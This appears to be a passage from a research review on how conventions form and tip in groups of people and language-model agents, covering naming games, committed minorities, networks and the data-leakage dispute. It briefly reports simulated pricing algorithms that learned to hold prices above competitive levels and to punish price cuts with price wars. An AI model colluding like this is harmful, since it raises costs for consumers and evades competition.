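### One predictive model for everybody

Disapproval works only on people who recognise it. The anthropologist Jean Briggs lived with Inuit hosts in northern Canada, who repeatedly warned her against showing emotion in public. She misunderstood the warnings, so they had to make their disapproval plainer and plainer.

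This kind of misunderstanding cannot arise in the formal model because all its actors share one predictive model and differ only in their memories. Leibo's group interpret the shared model as a common culture and say that their results require only that the actors' models be similar. In 2026 Leibo and colleagues supported this assumption by arguing that most of a person's predictive model forms in early childhood, along with a first language, and changes slowly afterwards. Adults with the same language and culture should therefore complete familiar situations in much the same way, so the average of their models can stand in for any one of them.

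For a lone deviator, though, the average threshold for switching may matter less than the thresholds that differ from it. Suppose that 24 actors can all see what everyone did in the last round, and that each switches once the share of the group that has switched reaches that actor's threshold. If every threshold is one half, no one follows a lone deviator. If the thresholds of the other 23 instead run from 1/24 through 2/24 up to 23/24, the average is still one half, but the deviator persuades the most easily influenced actor, those two persuade the next, and after 23 rounds everyone has switched.

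Real groups are rarely so evenly graded, and a single gap in the series would stop the process. Still, assuming a shared model removes one of the main ways an individual could start a change, which is to win over a few people who are unusually ready to follow. It also makes the effect of precedent hard to distinguish from any preferences that come with the model, a problem in later experiments with copies of one language model.

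### Doing without payoffs

In their 2026 version, Leibo and colleagues keep the product formula but drop *r* and the condition on group size. They add that a critical mass of people acting together can create enough new precedents to change a convention. They argue for much of the paper that their theory is simpler than its rivals. A theory based on payoffs has to assume that people maximise something and specify payoffs for every situation. Modellers have little to guide them in choosing the payoffs, and a small change in how the payoffs are ranked can reverse the result. Leibo and colleagues' theory needs only prediction, and can also explain where people's preferences come from.

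Because the prediction theory is so simple, it gives no break-even share in advance, whereas in the contract example anyone can work one out from the payoffs before any deal takes place. Researchers have to find *f* by measuring how people or language models respond to precedent, and almost any result would be consistent with the theory. The theory also gives a better practice no advantage unless the actors have heard, or learned in training, that it is better. That may be realistic, since people often keep to a worse practice because they don't know of a better one. But it replaces the question of what people gain by switching with the question of what they remember.

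Anagnou and Salge (2026), in *In Search of Machine Normativity*, take the opposite view, that a group can have norms only if its members have something at stake. They count a regularity in a group's behaviour as a norm only if the members maintain it by rewarding or punishing each other in ways that matter to them, and if similar groups could settle on different regularities. To test whether members maintain a regularity, a researcher removes their means of affecting what others have at stake and sees whether the regularity disappears.

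Two examples show how much a deviator's prospects can depend on how others can respond. In one, pricing algorithms in a simulated market learned to keep prices above the competitive level and to answer any price cut with a temporary price war. Across 1,000 runs with the same settings, they settled on different prices. In the other, trading firms race to react to price changes before their rivals. A new cable between Chicago and New York cut a signal's round trip from 16 to 13 milliseconds, and microwave links then cut it to 8.5. No firm can punish another for being fast, so if all of them agreed to stay slow, the first to invest in speed would undo the agreement, because it would profit whatever the others did. Leibo's theory would have to rely on what the actors had learned about profits and price wars to predict both outcomes.

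The two accounts may be closer than they sound. Anagnou and Salge say that an agent has a stake in something if it changes its behaviour when that thing is threatened, whatever is going on inside the agent. An actor that gives up *a′* after hearing disapproval might qualify. The accounts differ more clearly over habits that language models learn in training. Leibo's group counts these as precedents. Anagnou and Salge would say that a group of models is merely emulating a norm if its members have never done anything to maintain the pattern among themselves. A lone deviator in such a group would have to overcome what the other models learned in training and anything they remember of one another.

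## 2025–2026: Thresholds in populations of language models

Researchers can measure how a language model responds to precedent by giving it a short history and recording what it chooses next. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, did this with models playing the naming game. They also added committed minorities to the groups of models, as Centola and colleagues had done with groups of people.

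A typical population consisted of 24 copies of one model. At each step, two randomly chosen agents each picked a letter from a list. Each gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent saw the rules, its last five meetings and its score. The prompt didn't say that the agent belonged to a population, and described "Player 1" as playing 100 rounds with "Player 2". If one agent deviated, a partner that took the prompt literally would have thought its only partner had changed its mind.

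The models were Meta's Llama 2, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The populations started with empty memories and a choice of ten letters, and each converged on a single letter. All but the Llama 2 populations did so within 15 rounds.

### How one mismatch moves an agent

To study individual choices, the researchers cut the list to two letters, Q and M, and recorded which one Llama 3.1 chose after different histories.

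| What the agent remembers | Chance of Q next | Chance of M next |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.492 | 0.508 |
| Two matches on Q | 0.989 | 0.011 |
| Two matches on M | 0.001 | 0.999 |
| A match on Q, then it said Q and heard M | 0.064 | 0.936 |
| A match on M, then it said M and heard Q | 0.841 | 0.159 |
| It said M and heard Q, then said Q and heard M | 0.152 | 0.848 |
| It said Q and heard M, then said M and heard Q | 0.451 | 0.549 |

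After two matches on a letter, an agent tries the other letter at most about 1 percent of the time. But after one match and one mismatch, it usually switches to the letter it just heard.

A lone deviator can therefore get a partner to switch. Suppose everyone uses M and one agent says Q. The partner will probably say Q at its next meeting, where it will almost certainly hear M. Its memory then holds two mismatches in opposite directions, and it goes back to M with probability 0.85. Once it has matched on M again, it keeps using M.

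However, the partner's brief use of Q is also a deviation and can lead whoever hears it to say Q too. Suppose that agents remember only their last two meetings, that nearly everyone they meet still says M, and that they give up on Q once it has failed twice. An agent that has just heard Q says it at the next meeting with probability 0.84 and, if it does, repeats it at the following meeting with probability 0.15. On average, it passes Q on to 0.84 + 0.84 × 0.15 ≈ 0.97 others. This is just under one, so Q slowly dies out. If everyone uses Q and the deviator says M, the average is 0.94 + 0.94 × 0.55 ≈ 1.45, so M spreads.

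Populations of Llama 3.1 agents switched from Q to M straight away, without any committed agents, when Ashery and colleagues gave every agent a memory containing only matches on Q. The table suggests that occasional mistakes set this off. If each of 24 agents says M by mistake 1.1 percent of the time, the product formula implies that at least one will do so in about a quarter of all rounds. A few such mistakes are enough if each agent that switches causes more than one other to switch.

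The estimate for M is less accurate. Overturning M took ten committed agents out of 24, although a group so close to the dividing line should be easy to upset. The real agents remembered five meetings instead of two, which probably made them harder to sway.

Predicting text doesn't by itself make a model follow precedent this closely. Ashery and colleagues also tested a version of Llama 3.1 without instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to do what users ask. They replaced the letters with two random strings of characters, which this version chose about equally often at first. After two matches on the same string, it repeated that string only 61 percent of the time for one string and 78 percent for the other. In a group of such agents, a deviation would hardly be noticeable. Leibo and colleagues call a unilateral deviation a "low-probability completion", but how low the probability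 is seems to depend on the model's training as well as its memories.

### From one agent to two thirds of the population

Individual agents with empty memories had no significant preference between the letters Q and M, the only two options, but populations more often settled on M. All 40 populations of Llama 3 did so, as did all 40 of Llama 3.1, 36 of 40 of Llama 2 and 26 of 40 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Ashery and colleagues call M the strong convention and Q the weak one. They then started populations in full agreement on one letter and looked for the smallest number of committed agents that would convert everyone to the other.

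| Model | Population | Agents needed to overturn M | Agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48 | 6 (12.5%) | 1 (2%) |
| Llama 3.1 | 24 | 10 (42%) | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 24 | 5 (21%) | 5 (21%) |
| Llama 2 | 24 | 16 (67%) | 11 (46%) |

Claude's threshold is close to the 25 percent that Centola and colleagues found among people, but the other models' thresholds are far above or far below it. With too few committed agents, the populations ended up in a mixed state.

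Payoffs don't explain either end of this range. Both letters earn the same points, so the break-even share is one half. When 15 of the 24 agents in a Llama 2 population were committed to Q, each of the other nine could expect to meet one of them 65 percent of the time. With the rest still on M, an agent would have averaged about 48 points per meeting by switching, compared with 2 by staying. That advantage still did not convert them within the 30 rounds the researchers allowed. In the Llama 3 population of 48, the others met the one committed agent only once in 47 meetings and lost points by copying it, but they all eventually used its letter.

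The Llama 3 result is an exception to the claim that a lone deviator can't establish a new convention. The deviator caused the switch, since the same population kept to Q without one. But the researchers ran this test only three times, with agents that remembered three meetings. They also had to start the population on Q themselves, because no Llama 3 population starting from empty memories had settled on it. The deviator therefore moved the group to the letter it would have chosen if no convention had been imposed.

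A lone agent committed to Q had much less effect on a Llama 3 population that used M. Some of the other agents briefly had only matches on Q in memory. In Llama 3.1 populations that used M, agents tried Q more often, even when no agent was committed to Q, and then returned to M.

Thresholds vary as widely among other models. In *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), two models tip at 20 percent, five need 30 percent or more, and two keep their convention at every share tested.

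### Why large groups choose the same name

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026), in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, studied how the number of agents affects which name wins. They tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, Microsoft's Phi-4 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B with eleven pairs of words, such as "man" and "woman", that were already known to bring out biases in language models.

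Querying a model at every meeting would have been impractical for large populations. But with two words and five remembered meetings, an agent can have only 1,365 different memories, so Flint and colleagues obtained each model's choice probabilities for all of them and used these to simulate populations. In the cases they checked, the results closely matched simulations that queried the models at every meeting.

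When GPT-4o agents chose between "White" and "African", groups of three settled on "African" in 60 percent of runs, groups of ten in 72 percent, and groups of 100 in 98 percent. Groups of 1,000 settled on it in every run.

In a small group, whichever word gets ahead in the first few meetings can fill most of the agents' memories. In a large group, these chance effects average out, so even a slight tendency in how agents respond to their memories decides the outcome. The group size at which the outcome becomes certain depends on the model and the words. It was two agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall", and about 10,000 for QwQ-32B with "Black" and "White".

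A group can settle on a word its members initially disfavour. A single Llama 3.1 agent with an empty memory preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more usually settled on "gay". An agent's first choice is therefore a poor predictor of how it will respond to a history of matches and mismatches.

Above the critical size, similar groups never settle on different words. Anagnou and Salge count a behavior as a norm only if similar groups could settle on different ones, so they classify this result as "social scaffolding". Some of these cases seem to qualify as conventions under Lewis's definition, because in many of Flint and colleagues' populations the other word would have lasted if the agents had been using it.

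### Whether a small deviation dies out

To find out which conventions last, Flint and colleagues describe a very large population by the share of agents with each possible memory. Let *x*ₖ be the share with memory *k*, and let *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*) be the probability that an agent with memory *i* has memory *k* after meeting an agent with memory *j*. The shares change according to

d*x*ₖ/d*t* = −*x*ₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ *x*ᵢ *x*ⱼ *P*ₖ(*i*, *j*),

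where agents have one meeting each, on average, per unit of time. The first term counts agents that lose memory *k* because they have had another meeting, and the double sum counts those that acquire it.

At full consensus, every agent remembers five matches on the same word. Suppose a tiny share of agents have some other memory. These agents hardly ever meet each other, so the equation simplifies, and the deviation becomes a combination of patterns that each grow or shrink at their own constant rate, called an eigenvalue. The pattern with the largest eigenvalue, λ, eventually dominates, and the deviation then changes in proportion to e^(λ*t*). It dies out if λ is negative and grows if λ is positive. The sum in the Q and M example, 0.97 or 1.45, is a rough version of the same test, with a threshold of one instead of zero.

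The preprint, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2025), lists the largest eigenvalue for each word. For "straight" and "gay", two of the models give these results:

| Model | Word in use | λ | What happens to a small deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | gay | −0.818 | Halves in about 0.8 meetings per agent |
| GPT-4o | straight | −0.279 | Halves in about 2.5 meetings |
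| Llama 3.1 | gay | −0.060 | Halves in about 12 meetings |
| Llama 3.1 | straight | +0.255 | Doubles in about 2.7 meetings |

In a large GPT-4o population, either "gay" or "straight" would survive as the convention after a single deviation, although a population that starts with empty memories always settles on "gay". In a Llama 3.1 population, "straight" would not survive.

Both words resist small deviations in 32 of the 44 combinations of model and word pair. These include all eleven pairs for both GPT-4o and Phi-4, but only two for Llama 3.1. Resistance to a lone deviator is therefore common in these populations but not universal.

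A negative eigenvalue means that the effects of a small deviation fade once the deviation stops. A committed agent never stops deviating, so it keeps a few other agents away from the convention at any time. Their number is roughly proportional to 1/|λ|, which makes a convention with an eigenvalue of −0.06 about ten times as easy to disturb as one with −0.6. The calculation doesn't apply to large deviations, and a big enough minority can push the population so far from the convention that it doesn't return.

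Even an unstable convention can last as long as nobody deviates from it. If agents remember only matches on one word and never try the other, the convention stays in place. This is probably why the Llama 3 agents kept using the letter Q until a single committed agent joined them.

### Hubs, neighbours and the share of meetings

In Ashery and Flint's populations, any agent can meet any other. In *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (2026), Passaro, Flint and colleagues put the same four models on networks, again using the stored probabilities. To test committed minorities, they simulated 10,000 agents and looked for the smallest committed share that converted the population in at least half of the runs.

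On the most unequal network, agents had between 4 and 100 contacts, and nearly nine on average. Across all models and words, the median threshold on this network was 3 percent when the committed agents occupied the hubs (the positions with the most contacts), 16 percent when they were placed at random, and 35 percent when they occupied the positions with the fewest contacts.

These three thresholds are nearly the same if we count meetings instead of agents. The best-connected 2.6 percent of agents have about 54 contacts each, compared with an average of 8.6, so they make up about 16 percent of the partners that other agents meet. Agents placed at random make up 16 percent of partners when they are 16 percent of the population. The least-connected 35 percent have about four contacts each and make up 16 to 17 percent of partners. On a second network with more equal numbers of contacts, the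 thresholds were 6, 13 and 15 percent of the population, but all three correspond to about 13 percent of partners.

This fits Leibo and colleagues' view that a deviator's influence depends on how much of the others' memories it fills. A hub with 100 contacts takes part in about 23 meetings per round, while an agent with four contacts takes part in about one. The hub therefore sets many more precedents.

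Passaro and colleagues also compared fully mixed populations with a network in which every agent has exactly four contacts. The table gives median thresholds for committed agents placed at random. The strong word in each pair is the one that fully mixed populations settle on.

| Model | Strong word, full mixing | Strong word, four contacts | Weak word, full mixing | Weak word, four contacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
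| GPT-4o | 16.6% | 12.2% | 10.2% | 5.1% |
| Phi-4 | 28.8% | 12.8% | 26.2% | 10.2% |
| QwQ-32B | 43.5% | 42.2% | 23.0% | 7.0% |
| Llama 3.1 | 23.7% | 30.7% | 0.2% | 0.3% |

Most conventions are easier to overturn when agents have only a few contacts. Ellison's and Young's models suggest why. If 12 percent of agents are committed and everyone has four contacts, about 7 percent of agents will have at least two committed contacts. Those agents hear the new word in at least half of their meetings and can pass it on to their neighbours. When any agent can meet any other, everyone hears it in only 12 percent of meetings. The exception is Llama 3.1's strong words, which are harder to overturn when agents have few contacts.

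If GPT-4o's median thresholds with full mixing also held in small groups, a single committed agent could overturn a strong word in a group of up to six and a weak word in a group of up to nine. Chance plays a larger role in small groups, so the true limits may differ.

A very small committed group can overturn some conventions. On the two networks where agents had unequal numbers of contacts, Llama 3.1 had nine word pairs in which the weak word held as long as no agents were committed to the other. In six of these pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents among 10,000 were enough to overturn it. This is unsurprising, because one of the two words is unstable in most of Llama 3.1's pairs, according to Flint and colleagues' eigenvalues. By contrast, in 27 cases a convention held until at least 95 percent of the population was committed to the alternative.

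In a further 15 cases, all with Llama 3.1, the population abandoned its word without any committed agents. One was "short" with full mixing, even though its eigenvalue is slightly negative (−0.07), which means that deviations fade, but slowly. Agents may occasionally say "tall" by mistake, and these deviations can accumulate before they fade. Passaro and colleagues treat these cases as having no convention to overturn. This seems reasonable, but an average over the remaining cases then leaves out the most fragile ones.

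The network structure can also change which word is strong. Fully mixed GPT-4o populations choosing between "tall" and "short" settled on "tall" in at least 99.5 percent of runs. When each agent had only four contacts, the populations settled on "short" in at least 94.5 percent of runs.

Sparse networks usually slow agreement, by a factor of up to 12 for QwQ-32B with "she" and "he". In Centola and Baronchelli's experiment, the people who had four partners each never agreed on a name, but they had only 25 rounds and could choose any name. The simulated agents had only two words to choose from and up to 100,000 rounds.

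Having only two words also rules out intermediate steps. Passaro and colleagues note that with more words, a population may move from one convention to another through a third, which changes how many committed agents are needed for the switch. Schelling's third option worked in a similar way.

### Memory and the shape of a small network

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026), in *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, varied whether agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 meetings. They put 16 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash on each of eight networks, where every agent had three contacts and chose among ten letters. Four of the networks were decentralised, with short paths between any two agents. The other four, which the researchers call centralised, had tighter clusters or longer paths.

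Agents with longer memories agreed less often. On the decentralised networks, the share of meetings that ended in a match fell from 99.6 percent with a memory of 2 to 85 percent with a memory of 10. On the centralised networks, it fell from 94 to 89 percent. An agent with a long memory keeps acting on past meetings that no longer reflect what its neighbours do.

Memory had opposite effects on how long groups took to settle:

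| Network | Memory of 2 | Memory of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Decentralised | 419 meetings | 615 meetings |
| Centralised | 926 meetings | 190 meetings |

The centralised groups with long memories settled quickly because each cluster kept its own letter as a local convention. The agents that link clusters do worst because their neighbours follow different conventions, so these agents have to deviate from one to follow another.

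Mehdizadeh and Hilbert also compared the agents' choices with two simple learning rules. In fictitious play, an agent expects partners to choose as they did in the interactions it remembers and picks the best reply, much like the agents in Young's model. In reinforcement learning, it picks the option that has earned it the most per try. Fictitious play fitted the agents' choices better at every memory length. This helps to explain why one mismatch can have so much effect. Under fictitious play, seeing a partner choose the new letter can give an agent a reason to favour it, whereas a reinforcement learner would first have to try the letter itself.

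The study had no committed agents, so it doesn't measure how memory affects a deviator's chances of changing a convention. Centola and colleagues' model suggests that longer memory should raise the tipping threshold. But if longer memory also splits a population into clusters, a deviator may need to convert only its own cluster.

### When agents answer to the whole group

In a debate, each agent sees the answers of several others and can then revise its own, whereas in the naming game it hears from one partner at a time. Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, had ten copies of GPT-4.1 Nano debate which stocks to buy. In other debates, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged which of two answers to a question was better. The debates lasted seven rounds, and the task itself gave agents no reward for agreeing.

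Okawa varied the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often a model picks an answer other than its most probable one. At low temperatures, groups locked into a shared bias within a round or two. The investors favoured American stocks, and copies of GPT-3.5 favoured answers that GPT-3.5 had written. At higher temperatures, the agents' initial leanings had less effect on the outcome.

Okawa explains this with a model from physics. For two options, let *m* be the share of agents choosing the first minus the share choosing the second. Then

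*m*(*t* + 1) = tanh[(*J* *m*(*t*) + *h*)/*T*],

where *J* measures how strongly agents conform, *h* is their own leaning, *T* is the temperature, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. Without any leaning, a small majority grows if *J*/*T* is above 1 and fades if it is below. If *J*/*T* is 2, a split of 55 to 45 percent becomes 60 to 40 in the next round, then 69 to 31, and finally 98 to 2. If *J*/*T* is 0.5, the majority's lead roughly halves each round.

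The formula also suggests that a lone dissenter has little influence. Suppose an agent in a group of ten sees the other nine. With *J*/*T* at 2, it sides with the majority 98.2 percent of the time if the nine are unanimous, and 95.7 percent of the time if one of them dissents. Halving the temperature raises these figures to 99.97 and 99.8 percent, which leaves the dissenter with almost no influence.

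Okawa found that mixing different kinds of agents made the change from disagreement to lock-in more gradual. Some agents in a mixed group are presumably more likely than others to break with the majority. All the tipping experiments used homogeneous populations, which lack this variation.

Groups face a different problem when all their members must get a joint result right at the same time. In *High Volatility and Action Bias Distinguish LLMs from Humans in Group Coordination* (2026), groups of 2 to 17 adjusted their choices without talking, using only shared feedback such as "too high" or "too low". Language models changed their choices more readily than people did at every group size. Further training that made the models more likely to keep their choices narrowed the gap. If everybody corrects the same error at once, the group overshoots. When members readily react to every miss, a lone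 deviator also has more influence than its share of the group would suggest.

### Older models and current ones

The tipping thresholds for named models in this section come from systems released between 2023 and early 2025, so the exact figures probably don't apply to current systems. Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 came out within a few months of each other, but overturning M took 12.5 percent of the population in one and 42 percent in the other. Different population sizes and memory lengths may explain some of that gap.

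The general tendency to follow a majority has lasted longer. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026) reports tests of Gemma 3 27B, Qwen3 32B and GPT-5 mini in groups of 20 to 500. For all three, an agent's chance of adopting an opinion follows an S-shaped curve as more of the group holds it. In larger groups, the majority's pull stayed the same or grew slightly, and the agents' own leanings mattered less. The tests give no tipping threshold because the agents were choosing opinions, not names with payoffs for matching.

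Very small models may fail to form a convention. In *SIGN* (Zhang and Woisetschläger, 2026), 24 copies of Phi-3 Mini played a naming game in free text, and agreement averaged only 29 percent. It rose to 56 percent when agents had to state the name in a fixed format and sometimes automatically adopted the name their partner had used after a mismatch.

A lone deviator might have less effect on more capable models than it had on Llama 3. Ashery and Flint had their agents state a choice before giving reasons, so the agents could not reason in writing before choosing. A current model that reasons first and knows that its partners change might conclude that one mismatch is weak evidence of what the next partner will choose.

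None of these studies measured a tipping threshold for models as recent as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, which Chirra and colleagues tested. If such models adapt to unfamiliar partners as well as the programs they wrote do, they might use a deviator's word with a deviator they recognised and keep the usual word for everyone else, as Hawkins and colleagues think people do.

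## 2025–2026: Precedent or shared preference in language models

When 24 copies of a model all say "M", they may not be following a convention, because each copy might have said "M" without meeting the others. Their agreement would then not depend on the weight of precedent, so it would not be a convention under Millikan's definition. Anagnou and Salge give the example of animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the same water source. They behave alike because of the landscape, and none needs to know where the others drink. Copies of a language model could similarly behave alike because of their training.

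A lone agent that says "Q" may fail because the others follow precedent and remember many cases of "M", or because they share a strong preference for "M". In the second case, it would fail even if the others remembered nothing.

### The data-leakage dispute

Ashery and colleagues published their naming-game results in May 2025. Later that month, *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raised two objections. The first was that the simulation code cut an agent's list of names down to the matching name after each success, so the agent trivially chose that name again. The second was data leakage, which means testing a model on material it saw in training. Models have probably been trained on the research on coordination games, so they may just be reproducing its results.

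Barrie and Törnberg showed 14 models the rules of the game, ten times each. They asked whether the game resembled a known theory, what the best move was after a success, and how the game would end. Most models recognised a coordination game and said that a player should repeat whatever had just worked. Fewer, though still many, predicted that everyone would converge. Barrie and Törnberg think that disguising the names wouldn't help, because a model would still recognise the structure. Convincing evidence would require a game that no model had seen, or control over the training data.

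In June, the original team responded with *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025). The team asked models whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, and every answer was one player. If each player kept the first name that worked, as GPT-4.1 had recommended, different pairs would get stuck on different names. The team therefore argues that the agents can't simply have been following a strategy they had read about. This argument is a little hasty, since an agent could repeat a name after a success and still change it after a failure.

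The objection about the code seems weak. In the later simulations by Flint and colleagues, agents can choose either word at every meeting, whatever happened before, and nearly all the populations still agree.

The objection about leakage is harder to assess because training could supply either a rule for playing the game or a favourite name. Barrie and Törnberg's questions are about the rule. An agent that has read "repeat what worked last time" still has to find out what worked, so it is following precedent. People pick up such rules too, and Barrie and Törnberg mention research in which economics students were more likely than others to reach equilibrium outcomes in coordination games. A leaked rule is a reason not to call the agents' behaviour spontaneous, but they could still have a convention. A leaked favourite name is a bigger problem because the agents might agree on it without precedent.

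Some of the evidence in the reply suggests that the models weren't following a memorised rule, but doesn't rule out a preference for a particular name. For example, Llama 3.1 populations spontaneously switched from Q to M. A model following the rule "repeat what worked" would have stayed with Q, but a model that preferred M might well have switched. Switches from M to Q are better evidence against a preference. Llama 3 populations always chose M when they started with empty memories, yet a committed minority could move a population to Q.

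Flint Ashery and colleagues also say they chose the naming game because models could not use published results to decide which name to pick. They contrast it with the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. In informal tests in 2024, most models gave the literature as the basis for their choices in that game.

### Twelve models and a list of names

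In August 2026 Raad Bin Tareaf ran these games with SILICA, a set of five environments, some versions of which change the payoffs so that the published result is no longer rewarded. His study, *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, used twelve open-weight models, the largest with 32 billion parameters.

The ultimatum game gave one clear case of a memorised answer. Responders normally get nothing if they reject an offer, but in one version they received 40 points out of 100 for doing so. Qwen3-32B then rejected offers of 10 to 30 points and accepted 33 and 37, although it would have earned more by rejecting those too. Its cut-off was close to the one researchers usually report for people, a third of the total. Barrie and Törnberg's questions don't seem able to detect this kind of leakage. Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised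 the experiments, and the models' answers predicted none of their behaviour.

In the naming game, 24 agents chose from ten names and remembered their last five meetings. Bin Tareaf counted a convention as established when the names matched in at least 95 percent of the last 50 meetings. He then tested committed minorities of 10 to 40 percent.

| Model | Runs that formed a convention | Smallest minority that overturned it in at least half of runs |
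|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 20% |
| Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B | 100% | 30% |
| Qwen3-14B, Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 40% |
| Phi-3 Mini | 90% | 40% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 100% | More than 40% |
| Mistral 7B | 90% | More than 40% |
| R1-Distill 7B | 100% | Not tested |
| Qwen1.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | No convention to overturn |

Six models reached a convention after 50 meetings, the earliest point at which the rule could detect one. Bin Tareaf kept the full records for five of them. In all five, both agents chose the first name in the list in each of the first 20 meetings. With random pairing, about 20 of the 24 agents would have made their first choice during those meetings, so precedent can't explain roughly half of the 40 choices, which came from agents with no earlier meetings to remember.

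Bin Tareaf first concluded that these models were retrieving an answer rather than negotiating one. But every agent had seen the same ten names in the same order, and the program recorded the first name whenever it couldn't read an agent's reply. He therefore ran a control in which each agent saw the names in its own random order and the program recorded a random name for any reply it couldn't read.

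With shuffled names in this control, seven of the eight models still converged in all three runs, generally taking 1.5 to 2.6 times as long. The five models that had agreed at once needed 75 to 129 meetings and still settled on the same name. The eighth, Qwen2.5-7B, converged in only two of three runs and took 14 to 24 times as long as before. R1-Distill, the only model trained to reason, was no slower than before, but it settled on E instead of A.

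The control separates a preference for a position from a preference for a name. The five fast models evidently had both, since they kept the same name even without a shared first position. R1-Distill seems to have relied on position, at least when choosing a name.

The control doesn't show how much of the remaining agreement came from memory. Bin Tareaf takes the extra meetings as a sign that agents were now negotiating, which is plausible, but the time taken to agree doesn't prove it. Copies that ignored their memories and chose a favourite name 97 percent of the time would match in about 94 percent of meetings. About two times in five, they would satisfy the 95 percent rule after the first 50 meetings, and otherwise they would often do so soon afterwards.

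The tests with committed minorities are more informative, because copies that ignored their memories would never follow a minority. In one run, six committed agents took 162 meetings to win over the other 18 copies of Qwen3-32B. Seven of the models abandoned their established name when the minority was large enough, so precedent must have influenced them somewhat. Gemma 2 and Mistral kept theirs against every minority tested, which could mean that they gave great weight to precedent or that they strongly preferred the name.

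Bin Tareaf also changed the payoffs to reward agents for choosing different names. He reports that this did not reverse the finding that conventions form, which suggests that agents often kept matching even when they lost points by doing so. On Lewis's account, such matching would not be a convention, because each agent would be better off if its partner chose another name.

### Changing the precedents

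A more direct test is to change what an agent remembers and see whether its choice changes accordingly. In Leibo and colleagues' theory, an imaginary editor makes this change. With a language model, a researcher can make it by rewriting the history in the prompt. The researcher also needs to know what the model does with no history. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert left agents without memory out of their main experiment because such agents show only what the prompt produces, and checked first-round choices separately.

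The table shows the expected test results for three imaginary agents that choose between A and B. The last row gives Ashery and colleagues' measurements for Llama 3.1, with Q as A and M as B.

| Agent | Chance of A with no memory | After matches on A only | After matches on B only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a preference and ignores precedent | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| Follows precedent and has no preference | 50% | 99% | 1% |
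| Has a preference but also follows precedent | 95% | 99% | 10% |
| Llama 3.1 | 49% | 99% | 0.1% |

Llama 3.1 passes easily with these two letters. The agent in the third row is harder to classify. A population of such agents would always settle on A if it started with empty memories, but would probably stay with B if it started with B. Millikan requires only that people reproduce a pattern partly because of precedent. A could therefore count as a convention once the agents had a history of using it, but their first choices of A would not be conventional.

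Flint and colleagues came close to running the full test when they measured each model's choices for every possible memory. They did this without generating any text. A language model gives each possible next symbol a score, *w*, and they converted the scores of the two words into probabilities:

P(*i*) = e^(*w*ᵢ/*T*) / [e^(*w*₁/*T*) + e^(*w*₂/*T*)],

where *T* is the sampling temperature. They set *T* to 0.5, at which a word that scores one point more than the other is 7.4 times as likely. They called a model neutral between two words only if its choice with an empty memory was within about one percentage point of even.

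As with Q and M, a shared preference can exist even when first choices are neutral. With "her" and "his", the four models had nearly identical tendencies before any meetings. Populations of 24 then settled on "her" with QwQ-32B and Phi-4, and on "his" with GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. The test therefore has to include mixed histories and check whether one word recovers from a mismatch more easily than the other.

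Passing the test would show that the name depends on what the agents have experienced together, which is what matters for a convention. Anagnou and Salge count Ashery and colleagues' result as a norm for a similar reason, since different runs with ten names ended on different names. They add that it qualifies only weakly, because some names won much more often than others. Passing the test wouldn't completely answer Barrie and Törnberg, though, because a model could have learned from its training data to follow precedent.

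### Focal points between copies

Copies of a model can agree surprisingly often without shared history. In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked 301 people and 16 language models to name things such as a city, a colour or a positive number. Some only had to give a valid answer, some had to match an unseen partner's answer, and others had to avoid matching it. The table shows how often two independent answers matched.

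| Pair | Just pick | Try to match | Try to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14% | 31% | 4% |
| Two copies of one model | 58% | 72% | 27% |
| Two different models | 36% | 52% | 8% |

The first column measures shared preference. The rise in the second column comes from models looking for a focal point, much as Schelling's respondents did. Models chose the number 1 in 5.8 percent of cases when they only had to pick a positive number, but in 78.8 percent when they had to pick the same number, about twice the share among Schelling's respondents.

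Copies of Gemma 3 27B agreed with each other 92 percent of the time when simply picking, 92 percent when trying to match and 93 percent when trying to differ. Copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 61 percent of the time when simply picking, 85 percent when trying to match and 12 percent when trying to differ. Gemma's copies would look well coordinated in a naming game, although their agreement hardly depended on the incentives.

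When copies of a model try to give different answers, their reasoning often mentions the need for an obscure answer, but they then tend to arrive at the same one. They can give other answers. When Ballestero and colleagues had models list up to 100 answers and choose one at random, copies agreed only 12 percent of the time. Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed agreement by about two percentage points or less, in the useful direction both times.

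The options that stand out to models sometimes differ from those that stand out to people. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) gave models the multiple-choice questions from earlier experiments with people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. The models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones, where they favoured options in the middle of a range and missed cultural cues. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often reasoned at length and then chose the first option, which doesn't help players coordinate when each sees the options in a different order.

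### What "unilateral" means for copies

Ballestero and colleagues point out that two copies of a deterministic program always give the same answer to the same input, so neither can deviate alone. A copy of a language model can deviate alone only if something differs between it and the other copies, such as its memories, its instructions or the random draw that selects its next word.

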